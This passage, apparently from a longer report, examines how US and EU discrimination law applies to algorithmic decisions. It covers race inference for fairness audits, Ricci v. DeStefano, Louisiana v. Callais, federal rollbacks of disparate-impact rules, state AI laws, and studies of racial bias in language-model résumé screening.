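Equal selection rates can also mislead. If an advertisement reached only a few well-connected Black candidates, the employer might select both groups at the same rate from a pool that had already excluded most of the people it should have considered. Selection rates also don't measure how often a system is wrong about each group.

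### Inferring race from names and addresses

All these calculations need to know applicants' races. Outside mortgages, American lenders generally may not ask, so auditors estimate race, most often by a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts with the racial breakdown of people who share a surname in the US census and adjusts it for where the person lives:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ the sum of the same product over all races.

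For example, 30% of people with a particular surname might be Black and 70% white, and a neighbourhood might be home to 4 in every 10,000 of the state's Black residents and 1 in every 10,000 of its white residents. The probability that a resident with that surname is Black would then be (0.3 × 4) ÷ (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1), or 63%. If the neighbourhood's two figures were swapped, the probability would be about 10%. Some versions of this method also use first names.

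The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surname is unrelated to address. This assumption fails when relatives live near one another. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024) add in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* that the census often undercounts minority groups, and that its surname lists omit names held by fewer than 100 people.

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) tests how errors in inferred race affect an audit. The study took 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race and used software to infer it again from their names and addresses. The software was right for 81% of voters overall, but for only 65% of the 433,825 Black voters. It labelled 140,072 of them (32%) as white. The paper's higher accuracy figure for Black voters, 73.9%, is the share of people labelled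 Black who really were Black.

Mislabelling race tends to shrink the measured gap, because each inferred group includes people from the other. Suppose an employer selects 30% of white and 23% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.77, which fails the four-fifths rule. An auditor who infers race finds a smaller gap if one in five of the people labelled Black are white and one in ten of those labelled white are Black, close to the proportions in North Carolina. If the errors are unrelated to who gets selected, the rate is 0.8 × 23 + 0.2 × 30 = 24.4% for people labelled Black and 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 23 = 29.3% for people labelled white. The measured ratio is 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule.

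The mistakes are often related to the outcome. Xin and colleagues assigned each voter the average car-insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age group and sex in the same postcode, then calculated how much more each minority group paid per month than white voters.

| Group | Gap using stated race | Gap if mislabelling only mixed the groups | Gap using inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
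| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

The audit understated the gap for Hispanic and Asian voters and overstated it for Black voters by more than a quarter. The errors remained after controlling for age, sex and the neighbourhood's income, poverty and unemployment. The gap for Black voters was then $1.74 with stated race and $2.27 with inferred race. This is probably because the method tends to assign people to the most common racial group in their postcode. Black voters in mostly white postcodes are more likely to be labelled white, so the voters labelled Black come disproportionately from mostly Black postcodes, where premiums are higher. The study is a severe test of the method because these premiums vary only with postcode, age and sex, and the method uses postcode to guess race. The errors could be smaller for decisions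 that depend little on geography.

An auditor can avoid assigning labels by counting the person in the earlier example as 63% Black and 37% white, but this introduces a different error. For example, a lender might approve 60% of the white applicants and 40% of the Black applicants who share a surname and a neighbourhood. If half of that group is Black, every applicant counts as half Black, so the estimated approval rate is 50% for both races and the gap disappears. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues cite a proof that this method always understates the gap when lenders treat Black applicants worse than otherwise similar white ones. Their remedy uses the lending decisions to improve the guesses about race, and it made estimates more accurate on home-loan and voter data. It needs a sample of people whose race is on record, which many lenders don't have.

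Where a rule bars lenders from collecting data on race, these errors can hide a disparity from an auditor, so a lender with a ratio of 0.77 might look compliant. A lender accused on the basis of inferred race can also cite studies like this one to dispute the disparity. American regulators may also lose data on employers. A proposed rule from the EEOC (2026) would end the reports in which employers list their workers by race, and the commission voted 2–1 for the change in December, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race and sex* (2026). The reports cover only employees, so they can't be used to calculate selection rates like the ones above, but they show regulators which firms have unusually few workers of one race in a job category, which helps them decide where to investigate.

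### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union law has its own effects standard, called indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral rule is unlawful if it puts people of one ethnic origin at "a particular disadvantage", unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it. Once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant has to prove otherwise.

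Because European law requires a practice to be "necessary", the defendant has to show that no less harmful practice would achieve the same aim, whereas an American claimant has to find a better practice and show that the employer refuses it. Claimants can use statistics to show disadvantage, and European courts give statistics more weight than the US Supreme Court gave McCleskey's. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), Roma children in Ostrava were 27 times as likely as other children to attend special schools for pupils with learning difficulties. The European Court of Human Rights, which applies a separate treaty, found discrimination without proof that any official had intended it.

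In the Netherlands, students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and some claim it while still living at home. For about ten years DUO, the agency that pays the grants, used a risk score to help choose whose address to check. Students scored higher if they were younger, attended a vocational college or lived close to their parents. The score did not use ethnic origin, but students from migrant families are more likely to attend vocational colleges and to live near relatives. In 2023 journalists reported that these students were heavily over-represented among people accused of fraud. The government apologised in 2024, and later that year the Dutch data protection authority found that the method was discriminatory and illegal. The government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

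Preventing grant fraud was a legitimate aim, so the case depended on whether using these three inputs was a justified way to pursue it. There was a plausible reason for using each one, just as the Duke Power vice president had believed that diplomas would improve the workforce. A student who lived two streets from his parents could more easily pretend to have moved out, but he might also have found the cheapest room in the neighbourhood he knew. Checking only high scorers could not show which was more common, just as patrols couldn't reveal crime in places they never visited.

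DUO had no data on its students' ethnic origin. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, matched the students to its own records and released only totals for each group, so investigators could measure the disparity without DUO learning anyone's background. Xin and colleagues recommend having a trusted third party hold the sensitive data like this over guessing race from names.

Developers who want to use data on ethnic origin face the EU's general restrictions on processing it. The AI Act of 2024 makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems, a category that includes hiring and credit scoring. The exception applies only when the processing is strictly necessary, so developers can't use it if anonymous or synthetic data would serve. They must restrict access to the data, may not pass it to others, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias.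 In 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, as part of a package of amendments that became law in July 2026. The exception doesn't oblige anyone to supply the data, so a developer whose customers decline to state their ethnic origin still has to estimate it or find an institution that already has that information.

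## The legal conflict between race-blindness and the effects standard

An employer that applies the effects test learns which racial groups its model favours, and a bad result gives it a reason to change the model. Critics of the effects standard argue that if the employer would have kept the model had the racial figures been different, it changed the model because of race. They say a law that pushes employers to do this causes the discrimination it is meant to prevent. The Supreme Court faced this conflict in a case about fire department promotions.

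### The firefighters' exam in New Haven

In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, held written and oral exams to choose new lieutenants and captains.

| Candidates | Passed lieutenant's exam | Passed captain's exam |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25 of 43 (58%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |
| Black | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Hispanic | 3 of 15 (20%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

The city's rules required it to fill each vacancy from the three highest scorers still available, so it could consider only ten candidates for eight lieutenant posts and nine for seven captain posts. None was Black. The Black pass rate was 54% of the white rate on one exam and 59% on the other, far below the four-fifths threshold. Fearing a lawsuit under the effects standard, the city threw out the results and promoted nobody. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued under the intent standard.

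In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for firefighters who had sued New Haven for discarding the results of its promotion exams. The majority held that the city had rejected the results because the top scorers were white, which was intentional discrimination whatever the city hoped to achieve. An employer could take such a step only if it had a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would otherwise lose an effects case. The pass rates established only the first of the three steps in such a case, and the majority saw no strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that the city had refused an equally good alternative. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, thought the city had good reason to doubt its exams. The written part counted for 60% of the score because a union contract required it, and no one had studied what officers need.

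In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), counting the oral exam for 70% instead of 40% would have let New Haven consider two Black candidates for fire lieutenant. The majority replied that nobody had shown the new weights to be as valid as the old ones, and that changing them could well have violated a 1991 rule against altering employment test scores on the basis of race. An employer that retrains a model and rescores the same applicants does something very similar. But the majority also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

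Justice Antonin Scalia joined the majority and wrote separately about the constitutional question the Court had avoided. He reasoned that the government may not discriminate by race or order others to do so, and that the effects provisions come close to such an order because they "place a racial thumb on the scales" by requiring employers to evaluate racial results and act on them. He predicted a "war between disparate impact and equal protection", but left open the possibility that courts could avoid it by treating unequal effects as a tool for exposing hidden intent to discriminate.

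### Where Scalia's argument is open to challenge

An employer can comply with the effects standard without acting on race by showing that its test measures what the job requires. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that this is too burdensome to be realistic. The 1978 selection guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation for one kind of validation study, 19 for another and 25 for a third, so an employer might well find it cheaper to adjust its hiring until the racial gap disappears. The Office's main example of an employer yielding to this pressure is New Haven, and it does not estimate how many others have done so. Banks and colleagues describe effects lawsuits as scarce, which suggests weaker pressure, although employers may also change their practices to avoid being sued.

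Scalia's argument also does not distinguish between an employer that adds points to a Black applicant's score and one that looks at the racial results of a rule and then chooses a different rule for everyone. The second approach still gives identical decisions to two applicants with identical records. Someone who holds the anticlassification reading of equality could accept it, because it sorts nobody by race. Scalia objects to the employer's reason for choosing the rule, and he would object even if the rule itself were neutral.

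That objection has a precedent in *Feeney*, which defines discriminatory purpose as choosing a course at least partly "because of" its harm to a group. The lender that replaced Model A with Model B accepted a fall in white approvals from 70% to 68% in order to raise Black approvals from 50% to 58%. Its defenders would say it made the change in spite of the two-point fall in white approvals. Its critics would say that, when places are limited, choosing to help one group means choosing to burden another.

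### From Harvard's admissions to Louisiana's voting map

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had acted unlawfully by counting race in favour of some individual applicants. Its reasons included the crude racial categories, the lack of an end point and the disadvantage to other applicants. The decision covered Harvard, a private university, because Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids racial discrimination by institutions that take federal money, and nobody had asked the Court to reconsider its view that Title VI forbids whatever the equal-protection guarantee forbids. The case did not involve a rule that applies to everyone and was chosen after checking its effects on racial groups, though Chief Justice Roberts warned universities not to do indirectly what they could no longer do directly.

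*Louisiana v. Callais*, decided in April 2026, dealt more directly with the effects standard. In 1980, four justices had read the Voting Rights Act as covering only intentional discrimination, and Congress responded in 1982 by adding a results-based test to the Act. Lower courts later found that Louisiana's congressional map, which had one majority-Black district, probably diluted Black votes. The state drew a second such district, and non-Black voters sued. The Court ruled that the Act did not justify the second district, and it read the 1982 test to require circumstances that create "a strong inference that intentional discrimination occurred". Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that the majority had converted "an effects test, as commanded by Congress, into a purpose test".

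Five weeks later, an unsigned order in *Allen v. Milligan*, a dispute over Alabama's map, described *Callais* as resolving a tension between vote-dilution claims and "our colorblind Constitution". Banks and colleagues conclude that effects claims in other areas are now in danger. The 1982 amendment was perhaps the clearest instruction Congress has given to consider racial effects, so less clear instructions may fare no better.

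It is less certain that the reasoning in the voting cases applies to employment. A state that adds a majority-Black district sorts voters by race, whereas an employer that drops an irrelevant diploma rule does not sort applicants by race. Neither voting decision mentions job tests. In a 2015 housing case, the Court upheld effects claims under the Fair Housing Act, but it attached conditions because it feared that liability based on statistics alone would lead defendants to adopt quotas.

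### What the federal government has withdrawn

The executive branch has moved faster than the courts. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to eliminate the use of effects liability "to the maximum degree possible", reconsider pending cases that relied on it, and explore whether federal law overrides state protections.

| Action | Date | Whom it directs | What it leaves in place |
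|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14281 | April 2025 | federal agencies | statutes and private lawsuits |
| Justice Department rule ending its effects regulations under Title VI | December 2025 | the department, in overseeing bodies that it funds | the ban on intentional discrimination |
| Office of Legal Counsel opinion on Title VII | 9 June 2026 | the executive branch | court precedents and the 1991 statute |
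| Withdrawal of the EEOC's 1979 affirmative-action guidelines | July 2026 | the EEOC | Supreme Court rulings that allow some voluntary plans |
| Withdrawal of the EEOC's 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records | October 2026 | the EEOC | Title VII |
| Planned withdrawal of the EEOC's interpretation of the 1978 selection guidelines | at the White House for review by October 2026 | the EEOC, once final | Title VII and other agencies' use of the guidelines |

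The Title VI rule probably has the largest immediate effect on the systems described so far. In 2001, the Supreme Court decided that private people could not sue under Title VI's effects regulations, so only the agencies could enforce them. The rule covers police departments that take Justice Department grants, among other bodies. A resident who thinks patrol software sends too many officers to Black neighbourhoods can no longer ask the Justice Department to act on the unequal effect alone.

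In employment, private plaintiffs can still sue. The law firm Ogletree stresses that both the claim and the employer's defence come from the statute, which no agency can repeal. The EEOC can, however, withdraw the accepted method of proving that defence. Employers have relied on the 1978 guidelines to know what kind of study would satisfy a court, and Ogletree thinks judges may keep applying the same principles after the guidelines are withdrawn. The commission is dealing with the guidelines' record-keeping duties in a separate proposal. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the main withdrawal had reached White House review.

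Ogletree advises employers to keep analysing their hiring by race, but to have lawyers direct the work so that it stays confidential. That would lower the risk of an audit being used as evidence against the employer, but it would also make applicants less likely to learn what the audit found.

### Three limits on effects claims

The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether the effects provisions of Title VII were constitutional as the commission applied them. The Office answered that they were not, and proposed three limits that it said would make them constitutional.

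The first would let an employer meet the business-necessity requirement by showing that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose. Courts would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and high-school graduation requirements are job-related. The second would require claimants to prove that the practice itself, not something outside the employer's control, caused the disparity. The third would require a claimant to offer an alternative that is equally effective, including in its cost. The claimant would lose if reasonable people could disagree about its cost or effectiveness.

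The warehouse in the earlier example could keep its degree requirement under these limits. The requirement is helpful because it yields 25 more good workers than random selection would. The claimant's work-sample test does slightly better, with almost equal selection rates, but the warehouse would have to give the test to 2,000 applicants, whereas it can check for a degree on the application form. The cost of testing alone would probably defeat the claim.

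The first limit is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the Supreme Court struck down a diploma rule and aptitude tests. Under that limit, Duke Power's general belief that they would improve its workforce might be enough to make them "helpful". The Office also relies on the *Milligan* order for its claim that the effects standard conflicts with a colour-blind Constitution, but the Court has not said this about employment. The Office quotes the Court's sentence with its references to vote dilution and the Voting Rights Act replaced by "disparate-impact" and "Title VII" in brackets.

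Lower courts do not have to follow the Office, as Banks and colleagues point out, and its opinion cannot override *Griggs* or the 1991 statute. But the opinion has already shaped the EEOC's decisions. According to the law firm Seyfarth, Lucas cited it when the commission considered ending its workforce reports.

### Unequal effects as evidence of a motive

The three limits depend on the Office's view that effects claims exist to uncover employers who probably discriminated on purpose. *Griggs* is hard to reconcile with this view, because the company lost even though the lower courts found no discriminatory intent. The Office answers that there was still a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs and had introduced its tests on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair point, but the Court gave a different reason. Chief Justice Burger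 wrote that Congress had aimed the Act at the consequences of employment practices, not simply at employers' motives.

The Office's view fits scoring models badly, because they often produce gaps that nobody intended. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 employers chose their inputs to exclude Black applicants, and that 9 of those 10 have a large racial gap in their results. If 5% of the other 990 employers, about 50, also had a large gap, the chance that an employer with such a gap intended to exclude Black applicants would be 15% (9 ÷ 59). If training on unequal data produced large gaps for 60% of the 990, or 594 employers, the chance would be 1.5% (9 ÷ 603). The more often race-blind software creates disparities by itself, the weaker a disparity is as evidence of intent. Courts that use the effects standard only to detect intent would then have the least reason to intervene where unintended disparities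 are most common.

The Office would not infer intent from a gap alone. It would also need evidence that the practice had no plausible link to the job, or that the employer had refused an equally good alternative. A trained model will nearly always have a plausible link to the job, because training gives weight to inputs that help predict the label. An employer's model could include an input that, like the supermarket in the lending example, has no effect of its own on the outcome. The score would still predict better with that input, so the employer could call the input helpful.

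The check for a refused alternative would catch more cases. When several models perform equally well, a claimant's expert may find one with a smaller racial gap that costs no more to run, and offer it to the employer. If the employer refuses, the Office would allow a strong inference of discrimination, even though the original model's builders never thought about race. But if the employer accepts the offer because the gap is smaller, it has changed a neutral practice to alter racial balance, which the Office also calls intentional discrimination. These positions are difficult to reconcile. An employer's safest response would be to adopt the new model for another reason, such as better accuracy, and to record that reason.

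### Whether a firm may correct its model

Banks and colleagues describe an employer that tests a screening model and finds that it selects white applicants at a much higher rate than Black applicants. The employer then retrains the model on reweighted data, or switches to a less accurate model with a smaller gap. They write that a court following the reasoning of *Ricci* could treat either response as racial discrimination, though they think the Constitution should allow such corrections.

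Scholars disagreed about this before the recent decisions. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang warned in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) that courts would probably treat most methods for making algorithms fairer as affirmative action and apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and a close fit between that purpose and the use of race. Kim replied in 2022 that correcting a model does not classify anyone by race, so strict scrutiny should not apply. *Callais* and the Office's opinion make Ho and Xiang's prediction look more plausible, but no Supreme Court decision has settled whether a firm may choose among neutral models partly because of their racial results.

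The timing of the firm's change matters a great deal. The New Haven candidates had studied for months, taken the exam and earned places on a list before the city discarded it. Banks and colleagues note that *Ricci* might be limited to cases like this. A firm using a scoring model can often avoid this situation because it scores new applicants every month. It could honour existing results and use the corrected model only from the next round, when nobody has a result to lose. The majority's remark about designing tests in advance supports this approach.

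Legality also depends on the kind of change. Using a lower cut-off for Black applicants would violate the 1991 rule on employment tests. Reweighting the training data by race uses race to build a model that does not take race as an input, and its legality is uncertain. Choosing between two equally accurate models does not involve any individual's race, but it would still be unlawful under the Office's position on racial balance. To support that position, the Office cites a sentence in *Callais* about government decisions and a 2024 dissent by Justice Samuel Alito, but neither establishes a rule for private employers. Alito was objecting to the Court's refusal to hear a challenge to a Virginia school's admissions policy.

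Correcting an error is the easiest change to defend. Suppose an audit by race leads a firm to discover that its model was trained to predict supervisors' ratings, which are lower for Black workers who do the same work. Replacing the ratings with measured output makes the model better at predicting what the firm wants to know. The firm found the fault by looking at race, but it would have wanted to fix it in any case. If the racial gap had run in the other direction, the same evidence about the ratings would have justified the same correction. An employer that accepts a less accurate model only to narrow the gap cannot make this argument.

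Until July 2026, employers could also rely on the EEOC's 1979 guidelines, which let them act on an analysis showing an actual or likely disparity without first establishing that they had broken the law. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that good-faith reliance on those guidelines is no longer a defence. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that the withdrawal does not overturn *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), in which the Supreme Court let a company reserve half the places in a training programme for Black workers. While that ruling stands, a private employer has a good argument that it may also choose whichever of two neutral models produces the smaller disparity. Relying on *Weber* alone would be risky, however, because the Office mentions an argument, which it does not adopt, that later decisions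 have undermined the ruling.

### State laws on automated decisions

Effects claims also remain available under state law, according to the employment-law firm Littler, and some states have expressly applied them to software. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers to use artificial intelligence that has the effect of discriminating, and separately forbids them to use postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. The postcode ban would cover the district used as a proxy in the earlier examples, but the effects provision is needed when the supermarket becomes the proxy instead.

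Under California's rules on automated hiring systems, in force since October 2025, evidence of testing for bias, or the absence of testing, is relevant to a discrimination claim or the defence against it. This gives employers there a reason to check their results that the intent standard doesn't provide.

Colorado went further and then retreated. Its 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, defined to include unlawful differences in impact. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that the duty to prevent discrimination was repealed before it took effect. According to the privacy group EPIC, the new law also drops the requirements to run risk-management programmes, assess a system's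 impact and report to the state's attorney general.

The replacement instead gives individuals the right, after a decision has gone against them, to correct inaccurate personal information and, in some cases, to have a person reconsider the decision. These rights could help an applicant whose file wrongly records a late payment, but they would do little for an applicant whom the race-blind lender refused because of her district. Her address is correct, and a reviewer who looks only at her file will see nothing wrong. The disparity appears only in the combined results of many applicants, which firms no longer have to assess.

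Colorado's ordinary discrimination law still applies after the change. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the new statute also prevents developers and users from shifting responsibility for discrimination claims to each other by contract. A lender and the vendor of its score may therefore both decide to test for disparities anyway. The statute is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Colorado will also require employers to report their workforce data to the state from July 2027, even if the federal reports end.

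The Office of Legal Counsel's reading of Title VII does not change any of these state laws, but Scalia's constitutional argument could, because the Fourteenth Amendment binds states directly. If the Supreme Court held that a government may not pressure private firms to act on racial results, Illinois's effects provision would be as hard to defend as Title VII's. A narrower ruling that Title VII merely uses effects to detect intent would leave the Illinois provision in place.

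## Evidence from hiring

How much discrimination laws like Illinois's would catch depends on how hiring software treats applicants, and tests of the software disagree even about which race it favours. Most of these tests copy the experiments described earlier, in which researchers send employers matched applications under different names. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that applications with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks from employers in Boston and Chicago than those with Black-sounding names. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies and found that distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points.

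### Names on otherwise identical résumés

Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a recruiter's search tool can rank résumés by how close their numbers are to those of a job description. They put 120 names on more than 500 résumés and matched them with more than 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The models ranked white-sounding names significantly higher in 85.1% of the tests, and in some comparisons they ranked résumés with Black men's names lower in every test. These figures measure how often the models preferred one group, but not by how much.

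Gaebler and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, had several leading chatbot-style models assess real applications for teaching jobs in a large public school district, after altering names and other clues to race and gender. They found "moderate" disparities, which mostly persisted when they changed the application materials or the wording of the task.

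The largest test across generations of models is *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* by Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026). Following the design of Kline, Rose and Walters, they built 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings. The profiles in each pair had the same schooling, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. Fourteen models answered "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone screen.

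| Model | Released | Share of white-named candidates advanced minus share of Black-named candidates, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (could be chance) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (could be chance) |

GPT-3.5's gap is nearly the same as the one Kline and his co-authors measured in human employers. Of the 13 later models, nine advanced Black-named candidates significantly more often than white-named ones, and four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suspect that alignment training first overcorrected the old bias and then settled near neutrality. They did not test that explanation, and only one model in their panel, from 2023, showed the old bias.

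A small average gap can also hide many arbitrary decisions. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two candidates in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. The published figures imply that only the Black-named candidate advanced in roughly 2,180 of those pairs and only the white-named candidate in roughly 1,460. Most of these reversals cancel out, leaving a gap of three points. That gap would also easily pass the four-fifths rule. If the model advanced 53% of one group and 50% of the other, the ratio would be 0.94.

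Gao and colleagues gave the models little beyond a job title, a company, a place and a short profile. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added details that a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These details produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. Every model where gaps appeared, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Telling the models to avoid bias, which earlier studies had found effective in simpler tests, no longer worked.

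By contrast, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, cite an experiment in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to women. In their own test, five models estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés, each rewritten in twelve versions, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%, but the differences between racial groups varied between models. An employer therefore can't assume that a result for one model or task applies to the software it has bought.

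### Taking the name off

Removing the names from Gao and colleagues' pairs would leave two identical profiles. Because the models ran on a setting that gives the same answer to the same text, the gap would disappear. The race-blind rule works best in cases like this, where the candidates differ only in a signal of race. Removing names would protect white applicants from the newer models, just as it would have protected Black applicants from GPT-3.5.

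Real applicants differ in more than their names. Keita and colleagues gave each version of a résumé a name, an honorific, pronouns, a clause about the groups the person belonged to, and a few descriptive phrases. For gender only, they separated the effect of the name, honorific and pronouns from the effect of the phrases. Where they could detect an effect of the first three, it made up between a third and three fifths of the salary gap, and the phrases made up the rest. Removing the names would have left the part due to the phrases. The researchers chose stereotyped phrases, "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, so the gap left after removing names would probably be smaller with real résumés. For race, the equivalent clues would be a college, a church or a society for Black engineers. Some minority applicants already leave these off their résumés to avoid discrimination.

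A résumé without a name may also get a different score from one with any name. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with a nameless control. One model scored an underqualified candidate lower with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name, while some other models scored named résumés higher. This difference does no harm if every application is anonymous, but it would matter if an employer let applicants choose whether to include their names.

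Karvonen and Marks found the pattern in a model's internal activations that distinguishes one race from another and neutralised it, so the model could no longer use it, whichever clue had triggered it. Racial gaps usually fell below one percentage point and always below 2.5, with little loss of performance. Finding the pattern required examples labelled by race, so the method is race-aware even though it aims to make scoring race-blind. It doesn't remove the effect of differences in schooling or experience that the model would count for anyone.

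### Dialect

Even after an applicant removes every name and membership, the application still contains their writing. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), tested whether dialect alone changes what a language model predicts about a writer. They used 2,019 pairs of short texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and the other in standard American English. One text might begin "I be so happy" and the other "I am so happy". The prompts didn't mention race.

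For each of 84 occupations, the researchers compared how likely a model thought it that the writer of each text held that job. The score for a job is the average over all pairs of

log(p(job | African American English) ÷ p(job | standard English)).

Across four language models, the newest of which was GPT-3.5, writers of African American English tended to get less prestigious jobs. The researchers could not run this analysis on GPT-4 because OpenAI's interface did not give probabilities for all the occupations. In a separate test with imaginary defendants, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the others. When asked directly about Black people, the newer models gave mostly favourable descriptions. Training with human feedback had made these descriptions more favourable without reducing the bias triggered by dialect. Sun and colleagues later found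 a similar pattern with ambiguous words in Llama 3.

Guessing a person's occupation is a different task from deciding whom to interview. A model could correctly guess that one dialect is less common among professors, and the guess would do harm only if an employer used it to reject someone. The conviction test is harder to excuse, since the dialect of a statement has no bearing on guilt. GPT-4, the newest model in the study, dates from 2023, and the reversals in the name tests suggest that current models may score differently. But improvement on names doesn't establish improvement on dialect, because developers can train a model to handle names carefully without doing the same for dialect.

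### Ban the box

Withholding information can also widen a gap, as it did when American states and cities stopped employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Supporters of these "ban the box" laws hoped to help people with convictions, who are disproportionately Black. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 invented applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after the laws took effect. At companies that had used the box, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws and 43% more afterwards. Using national survey data, Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen found that the laws lowered employment among young Black men without college degrees by 3.4 percentage points. Employers who could no longer see records probably guessed from race, and Black applicants with clean records could no longer prove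 it. Software that follows a race-blind rule can't guess from race, as these employers could when they saw a name, but if it loses criminal records it may put more weight on an applicant's district, as the loan model did when it lost race.

### Learning only from past interviews

The name tests evaluate models that have already been trained. An employer that trains its own model on past recruitment has no outcome data for the people it never interviewed. Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman studied this problem in *Hiring as Exploration*, using applications for professional jobs at a large American company.

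They compared two kinds of model. The ordinary kind estimates each applicant's chance of being hired after an interview and picks the highest. The exploring kind adds a bonus for uncertainty, which is larger for applicants unlike those the firm has interviewed before. In a simplified version, the bonus is one standard error of the estimate:

score = p + √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share of similar past interviewees whom the firm hired and n is how many of them there were.

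Suppose the firm has interviewed 1,000 people with a common background and hired 200, and has interviewed 20 people with a rare background and hired three. The ordinary model compares the hiring rates, 20% and 15%, and keeps selecting people from the first group. The exploring model adds a bonus to each group's rate, which shrinks as the firm interviews more people from that group. The scores are then 21.3% and 23.0%, so the model selects people from the second group. If the firm interviews 180 more people with the rare background and hires 27, their hiring rate is still 15%, but the smaller bonus lowers their score to 17.5% and the model returns to the first group. If the firm instead hires 47 of them, the rate rises to 25%, which the firm would not have learned using the ordinary model.

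In Li, Raymond and Bergman's data, both kinds of model chose applicants whom the firm was more likely to hire than those its recruiters had chosen. But the exploring model more than doubled the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic, from about 10%, while the ordinary models cut it to around 5% or less. The company's past choices therefore limited what the ordinary models could learn, and fitting those choices more accurately made the interview pool less diverse.

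The researchers replayed old applications instead of running the models live, so they had to estimate what would have happened to people the company never interviewed. Their label was whether the company hired someone, so if interviewers undervalued Black candidates, both models would learn that bias. The main exploring model also used race as an input, which would break a race-blind rule. A version without race could still give a bonus to rare schools or unusual careers, which would raise Black and Hispanic applicants' chances to the extent that those records were more common among them.

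### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. Between 2017 and 2023 he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications, and was rejected for every one. In February 2023 he sued the company, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 and let him file another.

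The two standards produced different results in July 2024, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Judge Rita Lin allowed the effects claims to proceed but dismissed the claims that Workday had intended to discriminate by race and age. She accepted that Mobley had plausibly alleged most of what an intent claim needs, including that he was qualified and that the software could have worked out his race from his degree. But he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday wanted the result. Mobley argued that the company knew about its tools' unequal effects, and Lin answered that knowledge is not enough to show intent, which is the rule from *Feeney*.

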